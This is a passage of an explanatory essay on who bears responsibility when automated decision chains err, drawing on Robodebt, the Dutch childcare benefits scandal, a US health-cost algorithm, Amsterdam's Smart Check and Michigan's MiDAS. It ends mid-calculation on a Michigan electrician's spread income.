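# Accountability for errors in automated decisions that mix human and machine steps

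## The steps of a mixed decision and the kinds of responsibility

Public agencies and firms combine human and software steps to decide many questions about people, such as who owes money to the state, who gets a loan and who gets a job interview. A decision made this way is a *mixed decision*, and its steps, in order, form a *decision chain*. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe such a chain as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and extends to the effects of each decision and any later investigation. Their description covers both software that makes the decision and software that only gives information to an official who decides.

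When a mixed decision is wrong, it is often unclear who should answer for it. Some writers hold the employee who checked the result responsible, others the organisation that used the system or the company that built it. Some argue that there can be a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Others hold several parties responsible to different degrees. Writers disagree partly about facts, such as who could have seen the error, and partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings.

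### A benefits case, step by step

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A benefits office pays Joan Pell $400 a fortnight from January to June, while she is out of work. In July she finds a job and stops claiming, and by the end of December she has earned $26,000. The following year the office matches its payments against tax records, and its software calculates that Pell received $4,550 too much. The office automatically sends her a debt notice. Pell disputes it, and a clerk, who reviews only disputed cases, confirms the debt even though Pell owes nothing.

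In the first step, framing, managers at the office decide how to find out who received too much. They choose to ask whether a person's income on the tax record fits the benefit paid. They could have asked whether the person earned money in the fortnights for which she claimed, which is the legally relevant question.

The next step is data preparation, which means collecting, matching, cleaning, averaging and filling in records before anyone uses them. The software links Pell's two files by her tax number. The tax file holds only a yearly total, so the software spreads the $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. Feature selection happens at about the same point. This is the choice of which facts about a case the system uses and in what form. The system uses fortnightly income and leaves out the date Pell's job began.

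Only now does the explicit model run. This is the stated rule or trained predictor that turns prepared inputs into a score or verdict, and here it is a short formula. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $300 a fortnight, so over the 13 fortnights of Pell's claim the overpayment is

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = 4,550.

The office then applies a threshold and pursues any debt above $200. The notice is an automated action, meaning that it follows from a machine result without a new human decision. Human review comes after the notice, and only if the claimant objects in time. The last step is an appeal to a tribunal, which can call for payslips and is the first body in the process that is likely to look at them.

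Four parties run these steps, and none of them sees the whole chain.

| Party | What it controls | What it sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (the firm that built the software) | The code that matches and averages records | The specification, the code, test data | Individual claimants and their replies |
| Deploying organisation (the benefits office) | The question, the threshold, automatic notices, the number of clerks | Complaints, totals of debt recovered | How the code fills gaps in the records, unless managers ask |
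| Operator (the employee who runs the system day to day) | The timing of each run, the handling of failed matches | Logs and error lists | Wrong results that raise no error message |
| Reviewing human (the clerk) | The outcome of one disputed case | A screen with yearly income, fortnightly income and the debt | The averaging step, the date the job began |

Organisations seldom write down such a table. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for not specifying who is responsible. It recommends recording, for every stage, who can change a score or filter, who approves an outside action, how a candidate can contest data and what happens when sources disagree. The last item would have helped Pell, whose fortnightly reports of zero income contradicted the averaged figure.

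A list of owners can miss some risks, though. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from the interaction of components from different suppliers and stay hidden until someone uses the combined system. Pell's tax record and the benefit formula are both accurate, but the problem arises when a yearly figure is used in a fortnightly rule.

### Why the explicit model can pass inspection

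Suppose an auditor examines the formula alone. It matches the statute and returns the correct reduction for every income figure the auditor enters. The decision about Pell is still wrong, because she was not earning $1,000 a fortnight while she was claiming. Her true income was zero, and with that figure the same formula gives a debt of zero. This is an upstream error, meaning one that enters before the explicit model runs. An explanation of the model's output would not help her much either, because it would show only the correct rule that an income above $300 reduces the benefit.

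Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purposes for which an organisation uses it or in mistaken assumptions about design and use. They accept that explaining a model can be useful, for instance to engineers who want to improve it, but they object that research has concentrated on models and neglected the people and procedures around them. They also describe an "unwitting opacity", in which staff fail to record an organisational choice because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need the record. The decision to average Pell's income could easily go unrecorded in this way.

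Errors in how a prediction task is framed can be even harder to detect by examining the model alone. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a risk model behind a national child-welfare alert system in Latin America. The auditors found that the model predicted something other than the harm the system was supposed to prevent. Its headline performance score was 0.94, which a caseworker could easily take as a reason to give less attention to a child the system had not flagged. Such a score measures how well a model performs the task its designers set, so it cannot show whether they set the right task. This is a single case, and the institutions that commissioned the audit never published the full report, which limits what outsiders can check.

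*Audit Without Verification* (2026) frames accountability in chains of AI agents that belong to separate organisations as the question "at which step, under whose control, did the fault enter". In Pell's case, the fault entered during data preparation. It is less clear who controlled that step, since the developer wrote the averaging code and the office accepted it.

### What "responsible" can mean

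Finding the step where an error entered identifies a cause, but causing an error is only one sense in which someone can be responsible for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, the duties attached to a role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

Their test for causal responsibility is deliberately broad. A party is a cause of an outcome if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The averaging code, the threshold, the automatic notice and the clerk's confirmation all pass this test, and so does even the employer who filed an accurate tax return. The test therefore identifies the people worth questioning but does little to rank them by responsibility.

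Moral blame also requires that the party brought the harm about voluntarily, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist with or without fault. In common-law countries, a claimant who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. The party that is liable may not be the one to blame. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their analysis, which is a large omission for a benefits office because public law governs how such a body may decide. Cobbe and colleagues start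 from English administrative law, in which courts treat a decision as a process that begins before the decision itself.

The standard definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure that parliament then takes up. Bovens insists that transparency is not enough. If the office published its formula online, Pell could read it, but no one would have to explain or justify it to her.

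Responsibility also includes forward-looking duties to repair an error and prevent further ones. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares the makers and users of a decision system to the parents of a child who has done damage. Even if the parents did not control or foresee what the child did, other people expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze argues that the developers and the staff who deploy a system owe the same, because their professional role ties them to what it does. For Pell, this would mean a cancelled debt and a corrected procedure, without waiting for a finding of fault. Goetze concedes that the account is a sketch, and it does not settle who pays for the repair when the developer and the office each hold the other responsible.

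### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) splits the control condition into a causal connection with the outcome and the freedom to act otherwise, and shows how computers complicate both. Users see only some of what a system does. Designers rarely meet the people their choices affect, and the effects sometimes come years later.

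In a decision chain, one party can meet one condition and fail the other. The clerk controls Pell's case, since one keystroke cancels the debt. But the clerk lacks knowledge, because the screen shows a fortnightly income of $1,000 without indicating that software calculated it by dividing a yearly total. A programmer at the supplier knows that a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money, but has no say in whether the office sends notices without checking. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, describes the same split in terms of fault and cause, saying that the designer is typically at fault while the user's act directly produces the harm.

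One or both may still be to blame. Most philosophers hold that ignorance excuses only if it is not itself blameworthy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Someone who throws away an operating manual unread is not excused by not knowing what a button does. A manager who never asked how the software fills gaps in the tax data is in a similar position, especially if complaints like Pell's had been arriving for months.

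Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that blame for an ignorant act must derive from an earlier act that caused the ignorance, and that blame for the earlier act also requires awareness of doing wrong. Blame must then be traced back to someone who knowingly did wrong, and in an ordinary office there may be no such person. Critics reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she wasn't thinking of the danger. They add that a strict requirement of conscious awareness would let people escape blame by not thinking about what they do. This second reply is especially important for organisations, because managers can arrange what they and their staff find out.

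### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and she identified four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022), restated these barriers for machine learning, in which software derives its rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote.

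The barrier of many hands arises because so many people contribute to a system that no one person both made the faulty choice and caused the harm. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Machine learning involves even more people, since one group chooses the data and the task, another selects and trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Many teams also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which itself had many contributors.

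Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean errors in modelling, design or coding that the industry presents as unavoidable, as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". In 1996 this claim could be dismissed as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues observe that it has become more plausible, because a statistical model makes some mistakes however well its developers build it. Their example is a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error if the detector performs as promised, and can call the shortfall a bug if it performs worse.

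The scapegoat barrier is blaming the computer itself. A computer can cause harm, but it has no intentions and cannot bear blame, and people who accept it as the explanation tend to stop looking for human fault. With machine learning, a firm can shift blame in ways that sound more respectable. It can present a guaranteed error rate as unavoidable, even though people chose what rate to accept. It can also blame chance, since changing the order of the training examples can alter how a model behaves.

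Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does, often in the licence terms. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers now invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some blame the human user. Blaming the user is the reverse of the scapegoat barrier, in which people blame the computer.

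The restatement applies more to some mixed decisions than to others. Pell's debt came from a fixed formula, so nobody can blame statistical error, and calling the averaging step a "bug" would be wrong because somebody chose it. The barriers she faces are many hands and ownership without liability. If the office used a trained model to choose which claimants to investigate, the other two barriers would also apply, in their newer form.

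In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work treats the barriers one at a time and as obstacles that reform can remove. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identify 20 conditions that undermine accountability and eight links through which groups of conditions reinforce one another. When several firms share the work, for example, outcomes become harder to trace and each firm can deflect blame more easily. The criticism that earlier work treats the barriers one at a time is a little unfair to Cooper and colleagues, who call them interdependent but do not map the connections.

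In the more ambitious second half, Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try, because no available actor can both explain itself and face consequences. This holds only while the arrangement lasts, and arrangements can change. One of their conditions, "nominal responsibility", covers a person who is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. It rests on only six passages in their material, and it does not describe Pell's clerk, who has the authority to cancel a debt but lacks the information to use it well. The office could supply that information by showing the job's start date on the screen.

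## Errors that enter through data preparation and feature selection

Pell's false debt came from two choices that people made before the benefit formula ran. They spread a yearly income over 26 fortnights, and they left out the date her job began. A decision chain with a trained model involves many more such choices, because people have to decide what the model should predict, gather past cases and clean them before there is a model to inspect.

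### The stages before a model exists

In *Playing with the Data*, Lehr and Ohm (2017) explain machine learning to lawyers as an eight-stage process. They call the first seven stages "playing with the data" and the last "the running model".

| Stage | What people decide | How a later decision can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | What to predict and how to measure it | The measure differs from what the organisation cares about |
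| Data collection | Which records to gather and merge | The records cover only some of the people the system will assess |
| Data cleaning | What to do about missing and incorrect values | A guess enters the file and looks like a fact |
| Summary statistics review | Which extreme values to investigate | An impossible value stays in the data |
| Data partitioning | Which cases to hold back for testing | Analysts reuse the test cases, so accuracy looks better than it is |
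| Model selection | Which type of model to use | Nobody can tell which inputs mattered |
| Model training | How to tune the model and which inputs to drop | The model fits accidents in the past cases |
| Model deployment | How to connect the model to live cases and users | New cases differ from the past ones |

Analysts rarely go through these stages once and in order. They train a model, look at its errors, and return to the data. A fixed rule such as Pell's needs no training at all, so only the stages down to data cleaning have a counterpart in her case, and those were enough to produce a false debt. (Lehr and Ohm use "feature selection" in a narrower sense than the one used here, for dropping inputs during training.)

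Lehr and Ohm complain that legal scholars wrote almost entirely about the running model. They propose a "subject test" for spotting this habit, which looks at the nouns a writer uses for whatever is behind a decision. A writer who always uses "system" or "algorithm" has probably lost sight of the programmers and statisticians. This matters for accountability because a statistician, unlike an algorithm, can explain a choice to a court. Lehr and Ohm also reject the industry's description of machine learning as "more art than science". They argue that the steps can be put into words, so a regulator could require developers to keep records of them. Once a model is running, it is often too late to correct how it was built.

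### Records that are wrong, old or missing

Most mixed decisions depend on joining files that different bodies collected for different purposes. If a clerk mistypes an identifying number, one person's wages can end up in another person's file. Joining can also distort the data even when every match is correct. *Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of combining patients' personal details with their clinical records. Young people are less likely to have a clinical record, so many of them drop out of the joined file. A model trained on that file has little data about young people, although nobody decided to exclude them.

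Old records cause trouble when an organisation keeps using them. The Dutch tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them on more than 1.4 million people in 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters with 270,000 names. The Dutch data protection regulator fined it €3.7 million for the blacklist in 2022, and the regulator's chairman said that for over six years the list had often labelled people wrongly, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The tax authority had broken several rules, including those on accuracy and on how long an organisation may store data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022).

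According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist also raised a parent's risk score in the separate system for childcare benefits. An unproven suspicion on the blacklist thus became a feature in the childcare model. Someone who checked only that model would have found an input that looked like an official record, and would have had to ask another department how names got onto the list.

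Analysts must also decide how to handle missing values. Lehr and Ohm describe two options, which are to delete the incomplete record or to fill the gap with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. Deleting 100 records from a million usually does little harm, but it can matter a good deal if all 100 come from a minority with only 1,000 records in the file. The crudest form of imputation inserts the most common value. Stoyanovich and colleagues show how this goes wrong on a job application form where women leave the gender question blank more often than men.

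Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 2 of the men and 12 of the women leave the gender question blank. The file then contains 48 men, 38 women and 14 blanks. Because "male" is the most common answer, the software fills all 14 blanks with it. The file now lists 62 men and 38 women, with almost a quarter of the women recorded as men. If the employer later tests its system for bias against women, the test will not count these 12 applicants as women.

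Analysts can catch some incorrect values by looking for extremes, such as Lehr and Ohm's example of a ten-year-old in a file of credit card users. A wrong but ordinary value is much harder to notice, and imputation tends to produce ordinary values because it draws on what is typical. Pell's $1,000 a fortnight would pass any check for outliers.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

Pell's case simplifies what happened in Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services compared its records of past benefit payments, going back to the 2010–11 financial year, with income data from the tax office. When the two differed, it asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not account for the difference, the system divided the income evenly over the period on the employer's record, which was often longer than the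 period the person had actually worked. Services Australia, the department's successor, confirms that it used this averaging for "unexplained differences".

Robodebt's income averaging was a form of imputation, because the system did not have a person's earnings for each fortnight and filled them in with the mean. A poor estimate for one person has little effect in a training file that covers thousands of others, but Robodebt used the estimate as evidence against that person.

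The arithmetic works as it did for Pell. In an illustrative case, a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13 on a benefit of $500, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. Averaging gives $1,000 throughout, so in each benefit fortnight the system finds an overpayment of

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 425,

and over 13 fortnights a debt of 13 × 425 = 5,525, when the true debt is zero.

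Under the same benefit rule, averaging a recipient's income can give a correct result, an error against them, or an error in their favor, depending on how their income changed.

| Illustrative case | Correct total reduction in benefit | Reduction after averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 2,000 for 13 fortnights off benefit, then nothing for 13 on it | 0 | 5,525 | False debt of 5,525 |
| On benefit all year, earns 600 and 1,000 in alternate fortnights | 8,450 | 8,450 | None |
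| On benefit all year, earns 300 and nothing in alternate fortnights | 975 | 0 | Misses 975 |

Each extra dollar of fortnightly income between $150 and $1,150 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, until the benefit reaches zero at $1,150. If a person is on benefit throughout the year and their income stays within that range, their total benefit is the same regardless of which fortnight the income falls in. If their income moves outside the range, or they spend part of the year off benefit, the total depends on the timing of the income, which a yearly figure doesn't show.

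Averaging people's income was rarely harmless. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission into the scheme and summarised his findings on the blog Austaxpolicy in 2023. Among benefit recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from under 3 per cent for youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Many people also moved on and off benefits. In 2015–16 about 500,000 people started receiving the main unemployment payment and 325,000 stopped. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for half a financial year and claimed a student payment for the other half.

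The Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and Carney puts the total at $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. He notes that the departments already held data showing that their clients' incomes were not stable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which also examined who had designed and defended it, concluded in 2023 that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law.

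The Australian department used an average to set the size of a debt, although an average can show only that two official records differ. Such a difference is a good reason to ask questions, since some recipients really have under-reported. Carney describes the department's approach as a reversal of the burden of proof, because recipients had to find old payslips to disprove a figure for which the department had no evidence. The same mistake occurred in Michigan, where MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud, also spread income over time.

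### Choosing what to predict

With a trained model, the most consequential choice may be what to predict, which comes before anyone handles the data. Lehr and Ohm describe translating a general aim into something one could predict, and then into a variable one can measure. In their example, an employer that wants good employees could measure whether people are promoted, how long they stay or how much overtime they work, and each measure would favour different applicants. People often choose a measure for convenience, because it is already in a database.

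A variable can be accurate and still be a poor proxy, or stand-in, for something that nobody can measure directly. Court records reliably show who has faced gun charges, but Lehr and Ohm note that they are a flawed measure of how violent people are, because police never arrest some violent people and sometimes charge innocent ones. Checking the data against the court files would not reveal this flaw.

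The best-known demonstration is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost, because they reasoned that sick people cost more.

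Sicker patients cost more on average, but American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. At the score above which the system automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of this group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Race was not among the algorithm's inputs, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so neither inspecting the features nor running an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the problem. The researchers found it because they had medical records that let them measure illness separately from spending. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted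 a combination of health and cost, reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

The error in this case is unusually easy to identify because a better target was available and the researchers could show that it worked. Who made the error is less clear, and depends on how the developer presented the tool. A hospital that ranks patients by need using a tool sold as a predictor of cost has made the faulty substitution itself, but the developer shares responsibility for the substitution if it recommended the tool for choosing patients.

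### Nationality as a risk factor in the Netherlands

Features can do damage even if the target is reasonable. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents and the data protection regulator's findings to reconstruct how the model worked. Developers built it by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. It had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and an applicant's risk score was the total. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review.

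One factor in the model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", so applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, because the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty replied that a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends on nationality. Amnesty's argument is stronger, because a model that treats all foreigners alike still treats them differently from citizens. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the regulator reached the same view of the facts in its investigation. The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million, partly because inspectors had used second nationalities to decide whom to investigate (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

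The way the developers built the model made it hard to correct errors caused by a factor such as nationality. If officials had checked foreign applicants more closely in the past, they would have found more mistakes in those applications, and the past cases would have appeared to confirm that foreigners made more mistakes. The model would then send more foreigners for review. The model and the reviewing official also judged different things. The model estimated the risk that an application was *inaccurate*, which could result from a missing signature. The official who reviewed a high-scoring application could label it *fraudulent* without seeing the reason for the score.

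Staff sometimes used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The alert had covered at most about one in forty of them.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty attributes the harm to several causes, so one feature should not take all the blame. Among these causes were rules under which a minor error could oblige a family to repay large sums at once. The risk factors influenced which families came under scrutiny, and the repayment rules made the financial consequences ruinous for them.

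### Facts that the system leaves out

An omitted feature can be as harmful as a discriminatory one. Pell's office had no field for the date her job began, so no setting of the formula could have produced the right answer. In other cases, no database would normally contain the missing fact. The legal scholar Michael Rich, whose work Lehr and Ohm discuss, imagines a police officer approaching a man whom an algorithm has identified as a likely drug dealer. The man does not run away and seems to be handing out leaflets for a church event. Rich concludes that an arrest needs a human who can take in such facts.

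Lehr and Ohm answer that developers could add the missing facts to the data and retrain the algorithm. That would help with the next suspect if someone recorded what the officer saw, but it wouldn't help the man with the leaflets. A missing feature matters more to the person being assessed when the consequence follows automatically than when an official can act on what the system left out.

Removing a feature does not necessarily remove the information it carried. Postcodes can reveal a good deal about ethnic background. Stoyanovich and colleagues discuss a harder case, the scores from SAT tests that American students take before university. Average maths scores differ between racial groups. An employer who thinks the scores mostly reflect access to preparation courses may want to adjust or drop them, while one who thinks they measure ability will want to keep them. The data cannot show which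 employer is right, so somebody has to decide what the scores mean and be prepared to defend that decision.

### Amsterdam's attempt to select carefully

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid errors caused by bad features and careless data work when it developed Smart Check, a model for finding welfare applications that needed investigation. The city gave journalists from several outlets access to the model and test results, and they published their account in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

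Smart Check differed greatly from earlier Dutch systems. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, had shown that Rotterdam's fraud model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Smart Check used 15, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, took outside advice and tested for bias. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded them to drop some variables, but then rejected the whole project.

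The first version was nevertheless biased. The results below, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, all describe that version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
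| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. Tuning could not have equalised all four. Judging by the figures, about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with about 40 per cent of the others. When two groups differ in this way, a model that equalises the second row cannot also equalise the third unless it makes no false alarms. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

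The city's analysts reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among cases that had not warranted investigation. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city then stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than a member of staff could.

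Neither claim held in the 2023 pilot, when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the pilot that November.

Part of the failure goes back to data collection. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model referred any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Suppose that the score is a correct probability in a file where half the cases are positive, that the true rate among applicants is 7 per cent, and that nothing else differs. Multiplying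 the odds of 0.56 to 0.44 by 0.07/0.93 then gives an applicant at the threshold about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix with a higher threshold, but has no comparable explanation for the reversal of the bias.

The labels were another weakness. The city conceded that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and its fairness tests relied on the same kind of judgement to decide which flags were wrong. If investigators were quicker to find fault with some groups, the resulting errors would affect both the model and the tests meant to detect them.

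Amsterdam's experience shows that choosing features carefully is not enough. It is weaker evidence for the view of Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city and considered the project unfixable, because the pilot was short and the project's staff wanted another year to refine the model. Published accounts also disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, which affects how well the model can be compared with them. Earlier tests had found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers. To its credit, Amsterdam measured results on real cases and stopped the pilot when they were bad, which the operators of Robodebt did not do for years. A Dutch state commission on discrimination has since taken a position closer to de Zwart's, urging the government to stop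 large-scale data profiling for fraud altogether, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### How often data work is the source

Journalists and courts pick out the worst cases, so scandals cannot show how common upstream errors are. For "Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work" (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who were building AI for areas such as health, farming and credit in India, the United States and parts of Africa. They define a "data cascade" as a data problem that compounds unnoticed and causes harm at a later stage. Of those interviewed, 92 per cent had experienced at least one, and nearly half had experienced two or more in a single project.

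The interviewees described mundane causes. Sensors moved or got dirty after the developers had collected their training data. Engineers without medical or agricultural knowledge decided how to treat doubtful records. Colleagues left without documenting what a column meant. Data work also brought less recognition than building models, so it got less time and money. The 92 per cent is the share of practitioners who remembered such a problem, and it doesn't measure how many systems or decisions went wrong. But it does make it hard for a developer to say that such problems were unforeseeable.

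Australian officials discovered another averaging error while they were still dealing with Robodebt. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's 2025 briefing from the Australian Parliamentary Library, explains the practice, known as income apportionment. When a person's pay period did not line up with the benefit fortnight, the agency spread the earnings across two or more fortnights, which the law did not allow. The sums were usually smaller than in Robodebt. In Klapdor's example, the method creates an overpayment of $62.70 over four weeks. But it had been in use since at least 1991, and the government estimates that it could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. It did not depend on tax-office averages, and it probably also affected many Robodebt-era debts that the agency had calculated from payslips, which were supposed to be reliable evidence.

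Services Australia has since tried to work out which debts are wrong. Its internal papers, released through the freedom-of-information site Right to Know, describe a review of 313 undetermined debts. Staff had to open each file by hand, and they found that 79 of the debts did not involve employment income. Of the other 234, the agency had apportioned income in 179, or 76 per cent. Only 51 had enough evidence on file for a new calculation. When the papers were written, staff had completed six of these calculations. Three lowered the debt, three raised it, and the longest took six and a half hours.

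## How automated action reduces the chances to question and correct an error

An averaged income does little harm if someone questions it before the organisation acts. When staff process cases by hand, the official who opens the file may find the figure odd, a supervisor may refuse to sign the letter, or the claimant may argue at the counter. Automation can remove these chances to catch an error, sometimes as a side effect. Michigan's unemployment agency lost most of these chances when it automated its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015.

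### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face have always had some freedom in how they apply the law. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them "street-level bureaucrats". In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how this freedom shrank in Dutch agencies that awarded student grants and fined drivers. Officials first began to enter set facts into software that applied much of the law. Later, software handled most cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff designed the system, managed it or answered questions from the public, and no longer routinely decided individual cases.

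Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who turn legislation into decision trees and code. They saw some benefit in this, since software applies rules uniformly and leaves little room for favouritism. But system designers then make interpretive choices that would normally belong to lawmakers or accountable officials, and a citizen with unusual circumstances may find that nobody has the power to consider them. The account fits speeding fines well, because a camera can record a speed and a number plate, but Michigan automated the much harder question of whether someone had lied.

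### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It cost $47 million, according to the Michigan news outlet Bridge Magazine. In a December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan used contracts and testimony to reconstruct how the system worked.

The software compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, due in 10 days for people who had chosen electronic contact and 14 for those who used paper. If the claimant did not reply in time, the agency's decision rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled it. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose. MiDAS could not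 determine what a claimant had intended. It then issued notices and, if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, a demand for payment. If the claimant still did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2019) includes the wording of the questionnaire. The ruling took the claimants' allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. The questionnaire asked people why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The possible answers included "I needed the money", which is true of almost anyone who claims unemployment benefit, and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason", which describes an honest mistake.

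Many of the discrepancies came from "income spreading", Michigan's version of the averaging in Robodebt. The agency had wage totals for each quarter but paid benefits by the week, so the software divided the total by the 13 weeks of the quarter. Bridge Magazine tells the story of Kevin Grifka, an electrician whose employer laid him off in February 2014. He had earned $9,407.13 that quarter before the layoff and nothing after it. Spreading gives

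9,407.13 ÷ 13 ≈ 723.63

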